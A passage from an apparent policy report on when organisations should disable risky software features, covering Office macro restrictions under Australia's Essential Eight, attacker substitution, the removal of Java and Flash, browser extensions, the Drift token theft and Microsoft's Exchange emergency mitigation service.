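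The evidence that botched patches also caused that week's bank outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026, *A failure of implementation*) that they had, but JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch. Microsoft traced its outage that month to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

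Patching is expensive even when the updates break nothing. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security staff do not always have time to test each update fully, because there are so many updates and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

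These were patches, but switching a feature off can also break things that depend on it. In the example, society gains a net $10,000 a year when the firm switches the feature off. If a lost working day costs the firm $80,000 (200 people for eight hours at $50 an hour), a one-in-eight chance of losing a day to the change would cancel the first year's gain. But a firm that removes a feature altogether no longer has to patch it, and that saving grows as AI finds more flaws.

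### How AI changes the terms

An AI feature's value is much easier to see than its risk. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports two surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations, conducted in late 2023 and late 2024 with about 25,000 responses each. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. For an employee who costs $60,000 a year, that comes to $1,680, eleven times the $150 in the example. With 200 such employees, *V* is $336,000, and *p* would have to exceed 21% before the firm should switch the feature off. Including the outsiders' losses lowers that threshold only to 8.4%.

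That calculation probably overstates what a firm would lose by turning off one AI feature. A firm that offers staff another assistant loses only the difference between the two. The time savings are also what users perceived, and administrative records showed no effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%, so it is unclear how much the employer benefited. On the other hand, AI has become far more capable since 2024, so the savings may now be larger. Perceived savings also matter to the decision, because staff will cite them when somebody proposes removing the feature.

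Employers have become more permissive, as we would expect from these numbers. Many restricted ChatGPT when it first appeared because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that by late 2024 employers encouraged about 43% of workers to use chatbots, allowed another 21% to use them, and banned about 6% from doing so. Bans survived in some occupations where *L* is likely to be high, such as financial advice and legal work. The early restrictions may not have been a mistake, because by late 2024 38% of employers had their own chatbots, often adapted to meet data security rules, so some were allowing a safer product than the one they had restricted.

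Employers had not settled on a common view of the risk either. Within an occupation, observable features of the firm, such as age, size and productivity, explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encouraged chatbot use. Similar firms chose very different policies for similar workers. This would happen if employers were guessing at *p*, but it could also happen if managers differed in their enthusiasm for AI.

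Statistics on AI incidents do not supply the missing number. Choi cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no incident, this finding does not show whether weak controls raise the risk or how large the risk is. Choi also cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. The 74% figure is more relevant to *L* than to *p*, because an attacker who takes over an agent can use whatever access it has.

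With agents, *V* and *L* may therefore rise together. Choi models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, *α*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Its profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*,

where *θ* is the AI's capability, *μ* is the firm's readiness to use it and *λ* is the severity of a breach. The first two terms are the gain in productivity, less the cost of reorganising work. The third is the expected loss from a breach, which grows with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI more access. If *λθ* is greater than 1 and the firm spends the best amount on security, the most profitable level of deployment works out as

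*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

While capability *θ* is below *λ*, the firm deploys less AI as capability rises, because breach losses and security spending grow faster than productivity. For example, with *λ* and *μ* both at 4, the firm's best level of deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, then returns to 2 when capability reaches 9. Counting outsiders' losses raises *λ*, so at any given capability the best level of deployment for society is lower than the firm's choice.

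The result depends on capability and access going together, but Choi stresses that firms can separate them. Giving an agent only the files and permissions each task requires keeps much of *V* while reducing *L*, and is often better than switching the agent off. But in the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 22% of organisations applied their access controls consistently.

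## Disabling Office macros

Organisations have a long record of trying to restrict Office macros to the people who need them. An accounts clerk might use one of these small programs to collect figures from twenty spreadsheets into a monthly report, which saves an afternoon of copying. To do that kind of work, a macro can open files, fetch data and start other programs, with all the permissions of the person who opened the document.

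Those abilities are just as useful to criminals, who for years emailed macros in documents disguised as invoices or delivery notes. Before running a macro, Office showed a yellow warning bar with a button to enable the content, so the criminals added text to the document telling the reader to click the button. One click then let the macro download malware. The attack uses macros as Microsoft designed them to work, so there is no software fault to patch.

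### What the Australian rule requires

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) includes a rule on macros in the Essential Eight, its list of basic protections against cyberattacks. Organisations must keep macros off for anyone without a demonstrated business need, prevent users from changing the setting, block macros in files from the internet, and scan macros with antivirus software.

ASD grades each protection from Level 0 to Level 3, and those four requirements apply from Level 1 upwards. At Level 2, the organisation must also stop the remaining macros from calling the Win32 API, a set of functions that programs use to get Windows to do things. At Level 3, a macro may run only if it is in an isolated environment, is in a trusted folder or has a trusted publisher's signature. Somebody must check the macro for malicious code before it is put in the folder or signed.

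The rule allows exceptions, so an organisation can comply fully and still have many macros. ASD's published figures do not show how common exceptions are, because they count organisations rather than users.

The block on macros in files from the internet also applies to people who have an exception. A finance officer with an exception can keep using a colleague's spreadsheet macros but should not be able to run macros in a spreadsheet emailed by a stranger. Most useful macros are probably written in-house and most dangerous ones come from outside, so the rule should remove much more risk than value.

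### Compliance in the federal government

In 2025, 94% of Australian federal bodies answered ASD's annual survey. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 81% of them were at Level 2 or higher for macros, up from 68% in 2024 and 64% in 2023. The table below adds the 2022 results from ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) and *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023).

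| Protection | Mandatory before July 2022? | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting macros | No | 44% | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | No | 55% | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patching operating systems | Yes | 47% | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patching applications | Yes | 42% | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| User application hardening | No | 34% | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | Yes | 52% | 57% | 36% | 48% |
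| Restricting administrator privileges | Yes | 35% | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | No | 44% | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| All eight | | 19% | 25% | 15% | 22% |

Two other items on the list also restrict capabilities. Application control lets only approved programs run, and user application hardening removes unneeded programs and disables risky functions in the rest. Fewer than half of the bodies had reached Level 2 on either, so the macro figure is a poor guide to how organisations generally respond when told to switch features off.

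Since July 2022 the government has required its "non-corporate" bodies, which include the main departments, to reach Level 2 on all eight. The survey also covers government companies and other corporate bodies, which are exempt, so some of the bodies that fell short broke no rule, but many must have. About 180 bodies answered in 2025, of which 101 were non-corporate, and 22% of the 180, or about 40, reached Level 2 on all eight. Even if all 40 were non-corporate, about 61 of the 101 were still breaking a rule that was three years old. Only about 34 bodies fell short on macros, so at least about 67 of the 101 complied with that part of the rule.

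Bodies that manage one protection also tend to manage the others. If the eight results were independent, fewer than 1% of bodies would manage all of them. The actual figure was 22%, and it could not have exceeded 34%, because only 34% reached Level 2 on the least common protection, multi-factor authentication (asking users for more than a password). About two-thirds of those bodies managed the other seven too. Some organisations seem to be better at this kind of work than others, whatever the instruction.

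### Why macros did best

The 2022 rule change gives a rough test of whether making protections mandatory helped. Four of the eight protections were already mandatory, and the other four, including the one on macros, became mandatory in July 2022. Initially, an average of 44% of bodies were at Level 2 in each group. A year later, that average had risen by about 15 percentage points for the newly mandatory protections and by about 3 for the others.

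Part of that gap arose because ASD tightened its standards for both kinds of patching in November 2022. But the figures for the two older requirements it left unchanged, application control and administrator privileges, rose by only 5 points each. Participation in the survey also fell from 92% to 87% that year, and if the weakest bodies dropped out, every figure for 2023 is slightly too high. That would not explain why one group rose so much more than the other. Making the protections mandatory seems to have had a real effect.

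Macro protection gained 20 points that year, compared with an average of 13 for the other three newly mandatory protections. Part of the gain may be due to Microsoft, which in July 2022 began blocking macros in files from the internet for its customers generally. This let Australian bodies meet one of the four requirements with almost no effort. This explanation is conjecture, because the survey did not collect organisations' reasons for improving.

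ASD raised its standards again in November 2023. The following year, compliance fell for five of the eight protections but rose by 4 points for macros. The main changes ASD listed concerned patching deadlines, multi-factor authentication, cloud services and incident detection, rather than macros. Macros had previously ranked second, behind backups, and moved into first place in 2024 partly because the standard for backups became stricter.

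Other explanations are plausible but untested. An administrator can restrict macros through central settings in one supplier's products, whereas patching never ends and application control requires a list of every program the organisation uses. In 2025, 59% of bodies said old systems had hampered their work on the Essential Eight, and these systems may hinder patching more than they hinder macro restrictions. Exceptions probably help too, because an organisation can exempt its heaviest macro users and still report success.

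According to the trade publication FST, when the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined 18 large agencies in 2020, some said macros were hard to restrict because staff relied on them heavily, and most seemed to have accepted the risk and the resulting lower rating. iStart's *Cybersecurity ‘baseline’ remains out of reach for govt agencies* reports that some agencies also had trouble monitoring which macros their staff used. The later change therefore happened despite resistance from agencies.

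### When auditors checked the answers

All the percentages in the table come from organisations' own reports to ASD. They also include *compensating controls*, which are protections that an organisation uses in place of the ones in the rule. ASD accepts these if they protect the organisation equally well. In 2023 it published the results both ways. Without compensating controls, the share at Level 2 was 57% instead of 64% for macros, and 17% instead of 25% for all eight. So about a third of the organisations that reported full compliance had used a substitute for at least one requirement.

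An audit of Australia's Department of Parliamentary Services shows how such substitutes can fail. The department runs Parliament's computer network, which has 4,817 users and 10,951 devices. ANAO's *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services*, published in June 2026, judged its basic protections only partly effective. Seven of the eight were below the required standard, and the compensating controls did not cover all of the department's systems, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. The auditors also found little evidence behind the department's earlier self-assessments, although it had backed the latest one with tests. IDM does not name the protection that met the standard, so it is unclear whether the department's macro controls fell short.

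Restrictions are hard to impose in Parliament, whose network serves politicians and their staff as well as officials. Cyber Daily's *Australia’s Department of Parliamentary Services has only ‘partly effective’ cyber security stature* (2026) reports that the auditors found the department had not built the IT around these groups' different needs. According to iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall*, the department had explained an earlier shortfall by saying that full compliance would affect the flexibility of parliamentarians' software. It argued that ordinary government departments could impose restrictions more easily.

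But ordinary departments have also overrated themselves. In the 2020 audit of 18 agencies, only one had fully implemented the Essential Eight. Four had assessed themselves incorrectly, and iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* indicates that they had claimed to meet the standard. If so, four of the five agencies that made the claim were wrong. They told the auditors they had found it hard to work out what the requirements covered. Most of the 18 had also assessed their computer systems as a whole, without checking the finance and personnel systems that the auditors examined.

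A later audit again found that several agencies had rated themselves wrongly, according to iTnews' *Prime Minister's department among agencies to fail cyber security audit*. The chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees public accounts and audit (JCPAA) said the Auditor-General had found a "persistent optimism bias" in agencies' reports on their own security.

This should probably lower the 81% by less than the 2020 result suggests. ASD asks about individual controls and works out the level itself, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than asking an agency to choose its own rating. In 2023 it also began asking for more detail on compensating controls. The 2020 errors concerned the standard as a whole, whereas macro settings are fairly easy to look up. But every documented error of this kind makes agencies look better than they are, so the true figure is more likely to be below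 81% than above it.

Reported compliance can depend more on how the question is framed than on how honestly bodies answer it. ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government’s cyber resilience* describes two sets of results published in the same month. In a government-wide assessment of protective security, 92% of bodies were rated "Effective" overall, and 79% reported effective compliance on technology security. In ASD's survey, 22% had reached Level 2 on the Essential Eight. The two exercises measure different things, but a minister who saw only the 92% figure would have little idea that most bodies had not put the basic protections in place.

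Future results may be harder to compare. In October 2026 ASD launched the ASD Essentials, a successor to the Essential Eight, though organisations must meet their existing obligations until regulators tell them otherwise. The new framework gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve a given outcome. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) quotes Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, who said that asking whether an organisation's security works is better than asking whether it ticked a box, "but someone has to answer it". The parliamentary network suggests that answering it will be difficult, because compensating controls already gave the department that kind of freedom and it judged its own substitutes badly. ASD's report on 2026, due by the end of the year, will add one more data point to the old series.

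### Microsoft changes the default

Outside government, few organisations have to follow any rule on macros. In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting to block macros in files from the internet, but they had to know about it and turn it on. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block these macros by default in the Windows versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio.

When somebody downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows usually adds a hidden label, known as the Mark of the Web, to show that the file came from the internet. Under the new default, Office blocks macros in files with this mark. It shows a red bar instead of the yellow one, with no button to enable the macros. A determined user can still remove the mark by ticking a box in the file's properties, unless an administrator has prevented this. The default is therefore weaker than the Australian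 rule, which forbids users to change the setting and covers macros from every source. But users must now take several deliberate steps to enable the macros, rather than a single click that a criminal can easily talk them into.

Microsoft began the rollout with test versions of Office in April. In early July it withdrew the change after complaints from customers, some of whom relied on macros in files they received by email or downloaded from shared storage. The withdrawal alarmed security specialists, who had spent years asking for the block. Later that month Microsoft rewrote its instructions for users and administrators and restarted the rollout.

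The complaints show that a supplier faces the same trade-off as a firm, but for all its customers at once. It cannot know which of them depend on macros from outside, so a block will stop some customers' work without anyone in those organisations having chosen it. Microsoft dealt with this by letting administrators override the block or exempt trusted locations. It paused the block for only a few weeks, then restored it essentially unchanged.

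The main difference from ASD's advice is that Microsoft's change blocked macros in files from the internet even if an organisation did nothing. Small firms with no security staff got the block with the next update, like everyone else. It is unclear how many organisations then switched it off, and therefore how well the default has lasted.

### Where the attackers went

Proofpoint, which filters email for other organisations, counted campaigns (sets of related malicious emails) for *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number of campaigns that used macros fell by about 66%, while the number that used Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%. A shortcut is the small file behind a desktop icon, and criminals can write one that runs commands of their choice when somebody double-clicks it.

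The 1,675% rise means that nearly eighteen times as many campaigns used shortcuts, but criminals had hardly used them before, so the starting number was small. Proofpoint's figures also count each campaign equally, whether it consisted of a few dozen emails or a few million, and don't measure how many people fell for the emails.

It is hard to credit the new default with the fall, because few customers had the block for most of Proofpoint's period. Microsoft restarted the rollout in late July 2022, after that period had ended.

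However, criminals may have switched methods early, because Microsoft had published its plans in February and gangs that relied on macros had good reason to prepare. Proofpoint favoured this explanation, and found that at least ten of the groups it tracked had started using shortcuts since February. Microsoft had also begun to disable an older type of Excel macro by default in late 2021, so part of the restriction was in force for much of the period.

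Other methods of attack grew while the use of macros fell, which suggests that criminals changed their methods. If the fall had been chance, caused by gangs breaking up or pausing their work, or by starting the comparison in an unusually busy month, the other methods would probably have fallen too. This does not prove that Microsoft's announcement caused the change, because better filters and antivirus software were also making macros less profitable.

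Proofpoint's follow-up, *Crime Finds a Way* (2023), strengthens the case that Microsoft's block reduced the use of macros. Campaigns with macros fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2022 and had almost disappeared in the first months of 2023. A temporary lull would have ended by then, but macro use kept falling as the block reached more customers, as one would expect if the block worked. There is still no comparison group, because the default changed for nearly everybody within a few months.

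The follow-up also found that no single method had replaced macros. Criminals tried shortcuts, disk images, PDF files with links, and web pages that assembled malware inside the victim's browser. Around the end of 2022, many started using OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, because a OneNote page could hide a malicious file behind a picture of a button. Microsoft then blocked dangerous file types in OneNote as well. Gangs that had used similar techniques for years were now changing them every few months and copying whatever seemed to work for others.

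Some of these methods exploited flaws in the restriction itself. Windows did not initially pass the Mark of the Web on to files inside a disk image, so users could still enable macros in a document that arrived in one. Organisations that relied on Microsoft's default were exposed until Microsoft fixed the fault. Those that had turned off all macros for most of their staff, as ASD asks, were much better protected because their setting did not depend on where a file came from.

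### What substitution did to the benefit

Suppose that a restriction ends all attacks through macros, that a share *s* of those attacks comes back by another route, and that each one is then *e* times as likely to succeed as before. The share of the harm that the restriction prevents is

1 − *s* × *e*.

If attackers replace 90% of macro attacks with attacks using other methods, and these are 80% as successful, the restriction prevents 28% of the harm, even though macro attacks have fallen to zero. Nobody has measured either rate (*s* or *e*) for macros, so 28% is only an illustration.

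There are reasons to think that *e* was below 1. Criminals had favoured macros for years, presumably because they worked, and their constant experiments with other methods in 2022 and 2023 suggest that nothing else worked as well for long. The replacements are also easier to block. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to email a Windows shortcut, so a firm can block them all without disrupting its staff's work, which it could not do with spreadsheets. However, Proofpoint's data mainly covers email. If some gangs switched from attachments to buying stolen passwords or attacking unpatched servers, they would have dropped out of its figures while doing as much damage as before.

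How much an organisation gains by blocking macros depends on what others do. While most firms allowed macros, a firm that blocked them escaped nearly all macro attacks, because criminals had no reason to change their methods for one firm. Once Microsoft had blocked macros for almost everyone, criminals switched to new methods and used them against all firms, including those that had already blocked macros. A firm that turned macros back on today might escape macro attacks, because few criminals still send them and one firm would give them no reason to resume, but they would resume if many firms did the same.

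Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of Australian federal bodies at Level 2 for macros rose from 64% to 81%, but the criminals who send malware in bulk had largely abandoned macros before that period began. These improvements probably prevented fewer break-ins than they would have in 2020, when agencies were telling auditors that their staff could not do without macros.

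## Restricting browser plugins, extensions and connected apps

When Microsoft changed the macro default, customers could still turn macros back on. Browser companies went further with plugins such as Java and Flash, and eventually removed them. Customers had years before that to give up Java or Flash voluntarily.

### Java in the browser

The Java plugin let a web page run a small program on the visitor's computer. In January 2013 criminals were exploiting a flaw in Java to run their own programs. US-CERT recommended temporarily disabling Java in browsers, according to CISA's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013). The CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government sponsored, went further. It advised people to keep Java disabled even after installing the patch, unless they absolutely needed it, because more flaws might turn up (quoted in Cluley, *Unless it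 is absolutely necessary to run Java in web browsers*). In February, CISA's *Oracle Java Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2013) advised people to consider disabling Java until they had installed adequate updates. An organisation that switched Java off for a fortnight had therefore followed only some of the advice it was getting.

Java 7 Update 10, released in December 2012, added a single setting that turned Java off in browsers. The setting was easy to use, but IT World Canada warned that disabling Java could be costly for some organisations because a number of collaboration applications depended on it.

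Nobody seems to have published a count of how many users or organisations followed the advice. Counting was difficult partly for technical reasons. A developer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, noted that its code had no way to tell whether somebody had Java installed but disabled.

The closest thing to a measurement is data from the security vendor Websense on which Java versions people's browsers were using. Dark Reading's *The Scope Of The Java Problem* reports that 75% of users had a version at least six months out of date, and half had one more than two years old. Nearly 94% of browsers were vulnerable to the newest flaw that criminals were exploiting. These figures measure updating rather than disabling, and anyone who had disabled Java would probably be missing from the data. They suggest that most people who still had Java were paying it very little attention.

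Attackers kept finding targets after the warning. In July 2015, two and a half years later, hackers tried to infect NATO members' systems through a flaw in the Java plugin, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is finally killing off the Java browser plugin* (2016).

By then browser companies had started to act for their users. Mozilla disabled several versions of Java in Firefox by putting them on a blocklist, and it originally meant to help users move to a safe version. Google went further with Chrome 42 in April 2015, 27 months after US-CERT's warning. Oracle's *How do I disable Java in my web browser?* explains that this version disabled the standard way browsers support plugins. Oracle, which owns Java, announced in January 2016 that it would retire the plugin, a few months after the developers of Chrome and Firefox announced plans to drop plugin support.

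The browser companies probably found this easier than Oracle did, since Java was not their product. Organisations also lost less than they might have feared, because Java Web Start, which Oracle recommended to them, ran Java programs without a browser plugin. eWeek quotes Oracle explaining that many users still needed those programs.

### The Flash shutdown

Flash played animations, videos and games on web pages, and some suppliers used it to build control panels for business equipment. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020. It began blocking Flash content from running on 12 January 2021.

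Customers did not have to do anything on the day, because Adobe had already built the block into the software. Axway's *FLASH EOL*, a software supplier's note to its customers, says that every version released after May 2020 contained a "timebomb" that would stop it playing Flash content from that date. Keeping an older version would have been of little help, because Microsoft planned to block versions older than the June 2020 release and then remove Flash from Windows through an update.

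Adobe left an exception for enterprises. Administrators could list specific web addresses in a configuration file, and Flash would keep working there. Adobe said on its Adobe Community forum that the feature was for critical internal applications and that no setting allowed Flash at every address.

The exception only worked in a browser that could still run Flash, and browser companies were removing Flash support. The day after the block began, one forum user reported that a long-support version of Firefox still ran Flash and that its updates were easy to disable. The user expected to need Flash for at least ten more years, because so many management systems used it. But a browser that never updates also misses the fixes for its other flaws, so an organisation that froze its everyday browser to keep Flash could easily end up less safe than before the shutdown. It could reduce this risk by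 keeping the old browser on a separate machine and using it only for the control panel.

Exceptions were also awkward to manage. As the deadline approached, ServeTheHome's *Adobe Flash Player Sunset Looming Over Enterprise IT* advised firms to make their central policies add addresses to the configuration file instead of overwriting it, because a new policy could otherwise delete an exception that another team depended on.

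It is unclear how many organisations used the override, but some certainly still needed Flash after Adobe's three and a half years of notice.

### Browser extensions

Browsers still support extensions, which can block adverts, fill in passwords or summarise a page with AI. Many have to read the page to work, and the page may be an employee's email or a customer's file. Browser companies let administrators restrict extensions.

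A guide on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, describes the main settings for restricting extensions in Chrome and Edge. With a block list, the administrator names forbidden extensions and staff can install any others. This is the least disruptive approach, but it only stops extensions that somebody has already identified as a problem. With an allow list, the administrator blocks all extensions with a wildcard and then names the approved ones, which can differ between departments. The administrator can also block extensions by the permissions they request, such as access to cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website.

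Maintaining an allow list takes ongoing work. The guide recommends a process for staff to request new extensions and for IT to review them. Approved extensions also need to be rechecked periodically, because an update can change what they do.

The available figures on extensions come from LayerX, which sells browser security. Its report, *The Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026), found that 99% of enterprise users had at least one extension, about 25% had more than ten, and about 15% had an AI extension. It also found that AI extensions were three times as likely to have access to cookies and 60% more likely to have a known vulnerability.

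There seems to be no good figure for how many organisations use an allow list. The 99% figure would be possible even if every employer had one, because an employer might install the same password manager on every machine. A user with more than ten extensions is more likely to work somewhere with loose rules. LayerX's previous report put the share of such users at 53%, according to BetaNews' *Browser extensions leave enterprises open to attack*. The fall to 25% could mean that employers have become stricter, but it could equally mean that LayerX studied different companies. BetaNews also repeats the claim that security teams rarely monitor extensions. This may well be true, but LayerX sells extension monitoring and would be expected to find it.

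### Connected apps and the Drift theft

A *connected app* is an outside service with standing access to an organisation's accounts or data. It runs on somebody else's computers, so an employer can't find it by looking at an employee's machine, as they could with an extension. When an employee links a scheduling service to the company calendar, the calendar's provider gives the service an *access token*, a string of characters that the service presents instead of a password when it requests data. The service may also get a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone who steals these tokens can do whatever the app could do, without a password or login check, until the tokens expire or somebody revokes them. Tool servers attached to AI agents can hold tokens of the same kind.

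Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected it to customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records of their clients and sales. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that hackers stole access and refresh tokens associated with Drift in August 2025. According to CyberInsider, they used the valid tokens to query customers' databases and export the results, which they then searched for passwords and keys to other systems. The hackers used access that customers had granted to Drift, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's platform.

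According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, the theft began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft told customers that it had detected a security issue and asked them to re-authenticate the connection, which would invalidate the old tokens. It did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google warned the public on 26 August.

The vendors, however, closed the connections without customers having to act. Field Effect, a security company, reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day. Salesforce later disabled all its integrations with Salesloft's products. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that hackers had also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email feature,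 and that Google revoked the access tokens involved and disabled that connection too.

Customers probably would not have done this themselves within a day. In the Heartbleed experiment, fewer than 40% of the contacts who received a warning had begun to patch after eight days. Disconnecting an app is easier than patching a server, so customers might have acted faster here. But Salesloft's notice gave them little reason to hurry, and those who followed its instructions would have given Drift a new token before the public knew about the theft. Salesforce could close the connection itself, whatever Salesloft or the customers did.

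Still, the central shutdown came twelve days after the theft began and possibly after it had ended, and it could only stop further queries. A customer that had given Drift access to fewer records beforehand would have lost less data, however fast Salesloft moved. Customers also had to do much of the cleanup. Wiz advised them to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen and to replace the credentials for every other service linked to it, which Salesforce could not do for them.

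### Microsoft's emergency service for Exchange

Salesforce runs its own service and can change it for everyone at once. A supplier has less control over software that customers run on their own machines, as many do with Microsoft's Exchange email server. When Microsoft released urgent patches for Exchange in March 2021, it learned that many customers weren't ready to install them because their version of Exchange was too old. Microsoft published a tool that applied a stopgap with one click. It then added a stopgap to its antivirus software and told customers they only needed to keep the antivirus up to date (Microsoft, 2021).

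That September, Microsoft built the same idea into Exchange through a service described in its *New security feature in September 2021 Cumulative Update for Exchange Server* (2021). Once an hour, the server checks with Microsoft for a new "mitigation", a temporary restriction that protects against a known attack. If there is one, the server downloads a file, verifies Microsoft's digital signature on it and applies the settings. These may filter out certain web requests or disable part of the server until the customer installs a patch.

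The service is on by default, but customers can turn it off for the whole organisation or for one server, or block a single mitigation. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Makes Exchange Server Patches Less Optional* points out that an administrator now has to act to avoid the restriction.

Microsoft promised to use its emergency mitigation service for Exchange only for the most serious flaws, and has used it rarely. Microsoft's *Exchange Emergency Mitigation service* lists a harmless test and one real mitigation, M1, for a flaw from 2022. M2 came in May 2026, when attackers were using specially written emails to run code in the browsers of people reading their mail in Outlook's web version. Microsoft had no patch yet. It sent out M2 automatically, while CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw, according to Messageware's *Patch Tuesday Exchange Server Security Updates for June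 2026* (2026).

It is unclear how many customers have turned the service off or refused M2. Microsoft could probably make a good estimate, because servers that share diagnostic data with it report which mitigations their administrators have blocked.

### Broken functions, lost control and dependence

M2 stopped some things from working. Crazy Domains (2026), a hosting company, warned its customers that they might be unable to print calendars in the web version of Outlook, that images inside emails might not appear, and that monitoring systems might raise alerts. In a reply to a customer, Microsoft acknowledged that some organisations were "really hurting".

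Microsoft replied that customers could block and remove M2 once they had installed the June patch, which fixed the flaw. But Microsoft (2026) recommended leaving M2 in place for a while as extra protection, and only in July told customers to remove it after installing that month's update. The June patch did not remove M2 automatically. An administrator had to block M2, so that the service would not put it back within the hour, and then delete its rules by hand. Organisations that did not know this could install the patch and still be unable to print their calendars.

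On 6 December 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the web version of Outlook that attackers were already exploiting. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the Exchange Server December 2026 vulnerability CVE-2026-145693* (2026), M2 also works against this flaw, so servers that had never removed it were already protected. This somewhat strengthened the case for leaving M2 on. Microsoft switched it back on automatically for the rest, but the service does not reapply a mitigation that an administrator has blocked. Organisations that blocked M2 in the summer may therefore have to lift the block themselves.

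Large organisations may object less to any particular restriction than to losing control over when it takes effect. They usually test changes before applying them to an email system that thousands of people use, and an hourly automatic change leaves no time for that. The service reverses its changes to a configuration file if any of them fails, but that doesn't help if they all succeed and the calendar stops working. An organisation with a capable security team can turn the service off and apply mitigations by hand. Microsoft built the service mainly for customers without such a team, who would otherwise probably have applied nothing. The opt-out therefore suits both groups fairly well, provided that organisations that use it act on warnings.

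The concern about depending on the supplier is harder to answer. A channel that can disable functions on customers' email servers would be very useful to an attacker, so each server checks the signature on every file. According to Microsoft, from July 2026 this check would make any server without the June update reject new mitigations and log an error about an unknown issuer. Those servers therefore could not receive the December mitigation through the service. Their owners probably include many of the organisations with no security staff, for whom Microsoft designed the service.

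The supplier also decides which customers to protect. Microsoft released the December mitigation through the service only for the current edition of Exchange and called older versions "permanently vulnerable". It had reasons to stop supporting old software, but it also had a commercial interest because it sells the replacement.

Microsoft intends to apply more security fixes automatically. It argued in *New Investments to Reduce On-Premises Security Risk* (2026) that AI helps less skilled attackers work faster and gives customers less time to respond. According to de Rooij's *Ignite 2026 Digest* (2026), Microsoft plans a second version of the mitigation service, again on by default, and automatic security updates from February 2027 if testing goes well. It wants even slow customers to install patches within roughly 30 to 45 days.

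### Supplier removal compared with customer action

A supplier that removes a feature largely takes care of four of the six steps from an instruction to lower risk. The customer doesn't have to read a warning, decide to comply, find a setting or apply it everywhere. But the customer can still reverse the change if the supplier allows it, and staff or attackers can still move to another route.

| Feature | Who removed or restricted it | Time customers had to act first | How a customer could keep it |
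|---|---|---|---|
| Java plugin in Chrome | Google | 27 months after US-CERT's warning | Another browser, while it still supported plugins |
| Flash | Adobe and browser companies | Three and a half years after Adobe's announcement | Adobe's exception and an old browser |
| Drift's connection to Salesforce | Salesloft, then Salesforce | Almost none | No way once Salesforce had disabled it |
| Some functions of web Outlook | Microsoft | Almost none | Block and remove the mitigation |

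Suppliers were not always quick. The response for Java took years and the response for Exchange took days, even though criminals were already exploiting Java in January 2013 and Exchange in May 2026. The difference probably lies in how much customers stood to lose. Microsoft's mitigation broke a few functions for a few months, whereas organisations had built whole applications on Java and Flash and needed time to replace them. Suppliers also have to consider their sales.

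These cases are also a biased sample, because in each one a company eventually decided to act. Browser companies have not removed extensions, which remain popular, and each employer still has to decide what to allow. The cases don't show how much harm removal prevented either, because attackers who could no longer use Java or Flash may have switched to other methods, as happened with macros.

The prospect of removal can change behaviour before a feature is removed. Chrome's 2015 change also affected Unity, a plugin for 3D games. Google had announced in 2013 that it would drop such plugins, and eWeek reports Google's finding that the share of browsers using Unity's plugin fell from 9% that year to less than 2% in late 2014. Players may have been losing interest anyway, but many developers had already moved their games to a technology that needed no plugin. Merely advising users to disable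 the plugin would have given those developers much less reason to rebuild their games.

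## Whether AI features can be switched off and stay off

Browser companies eventually removed Java and Flash for everybody, but suppliers are still adding AI features. Microsoft, Google and Apple have added assistants to products that organisations already use, often switched on by default. An organisation that doesn't want one has to find a setting that turns it off, and then keep that setting working.

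### Five places to switch off an assistant

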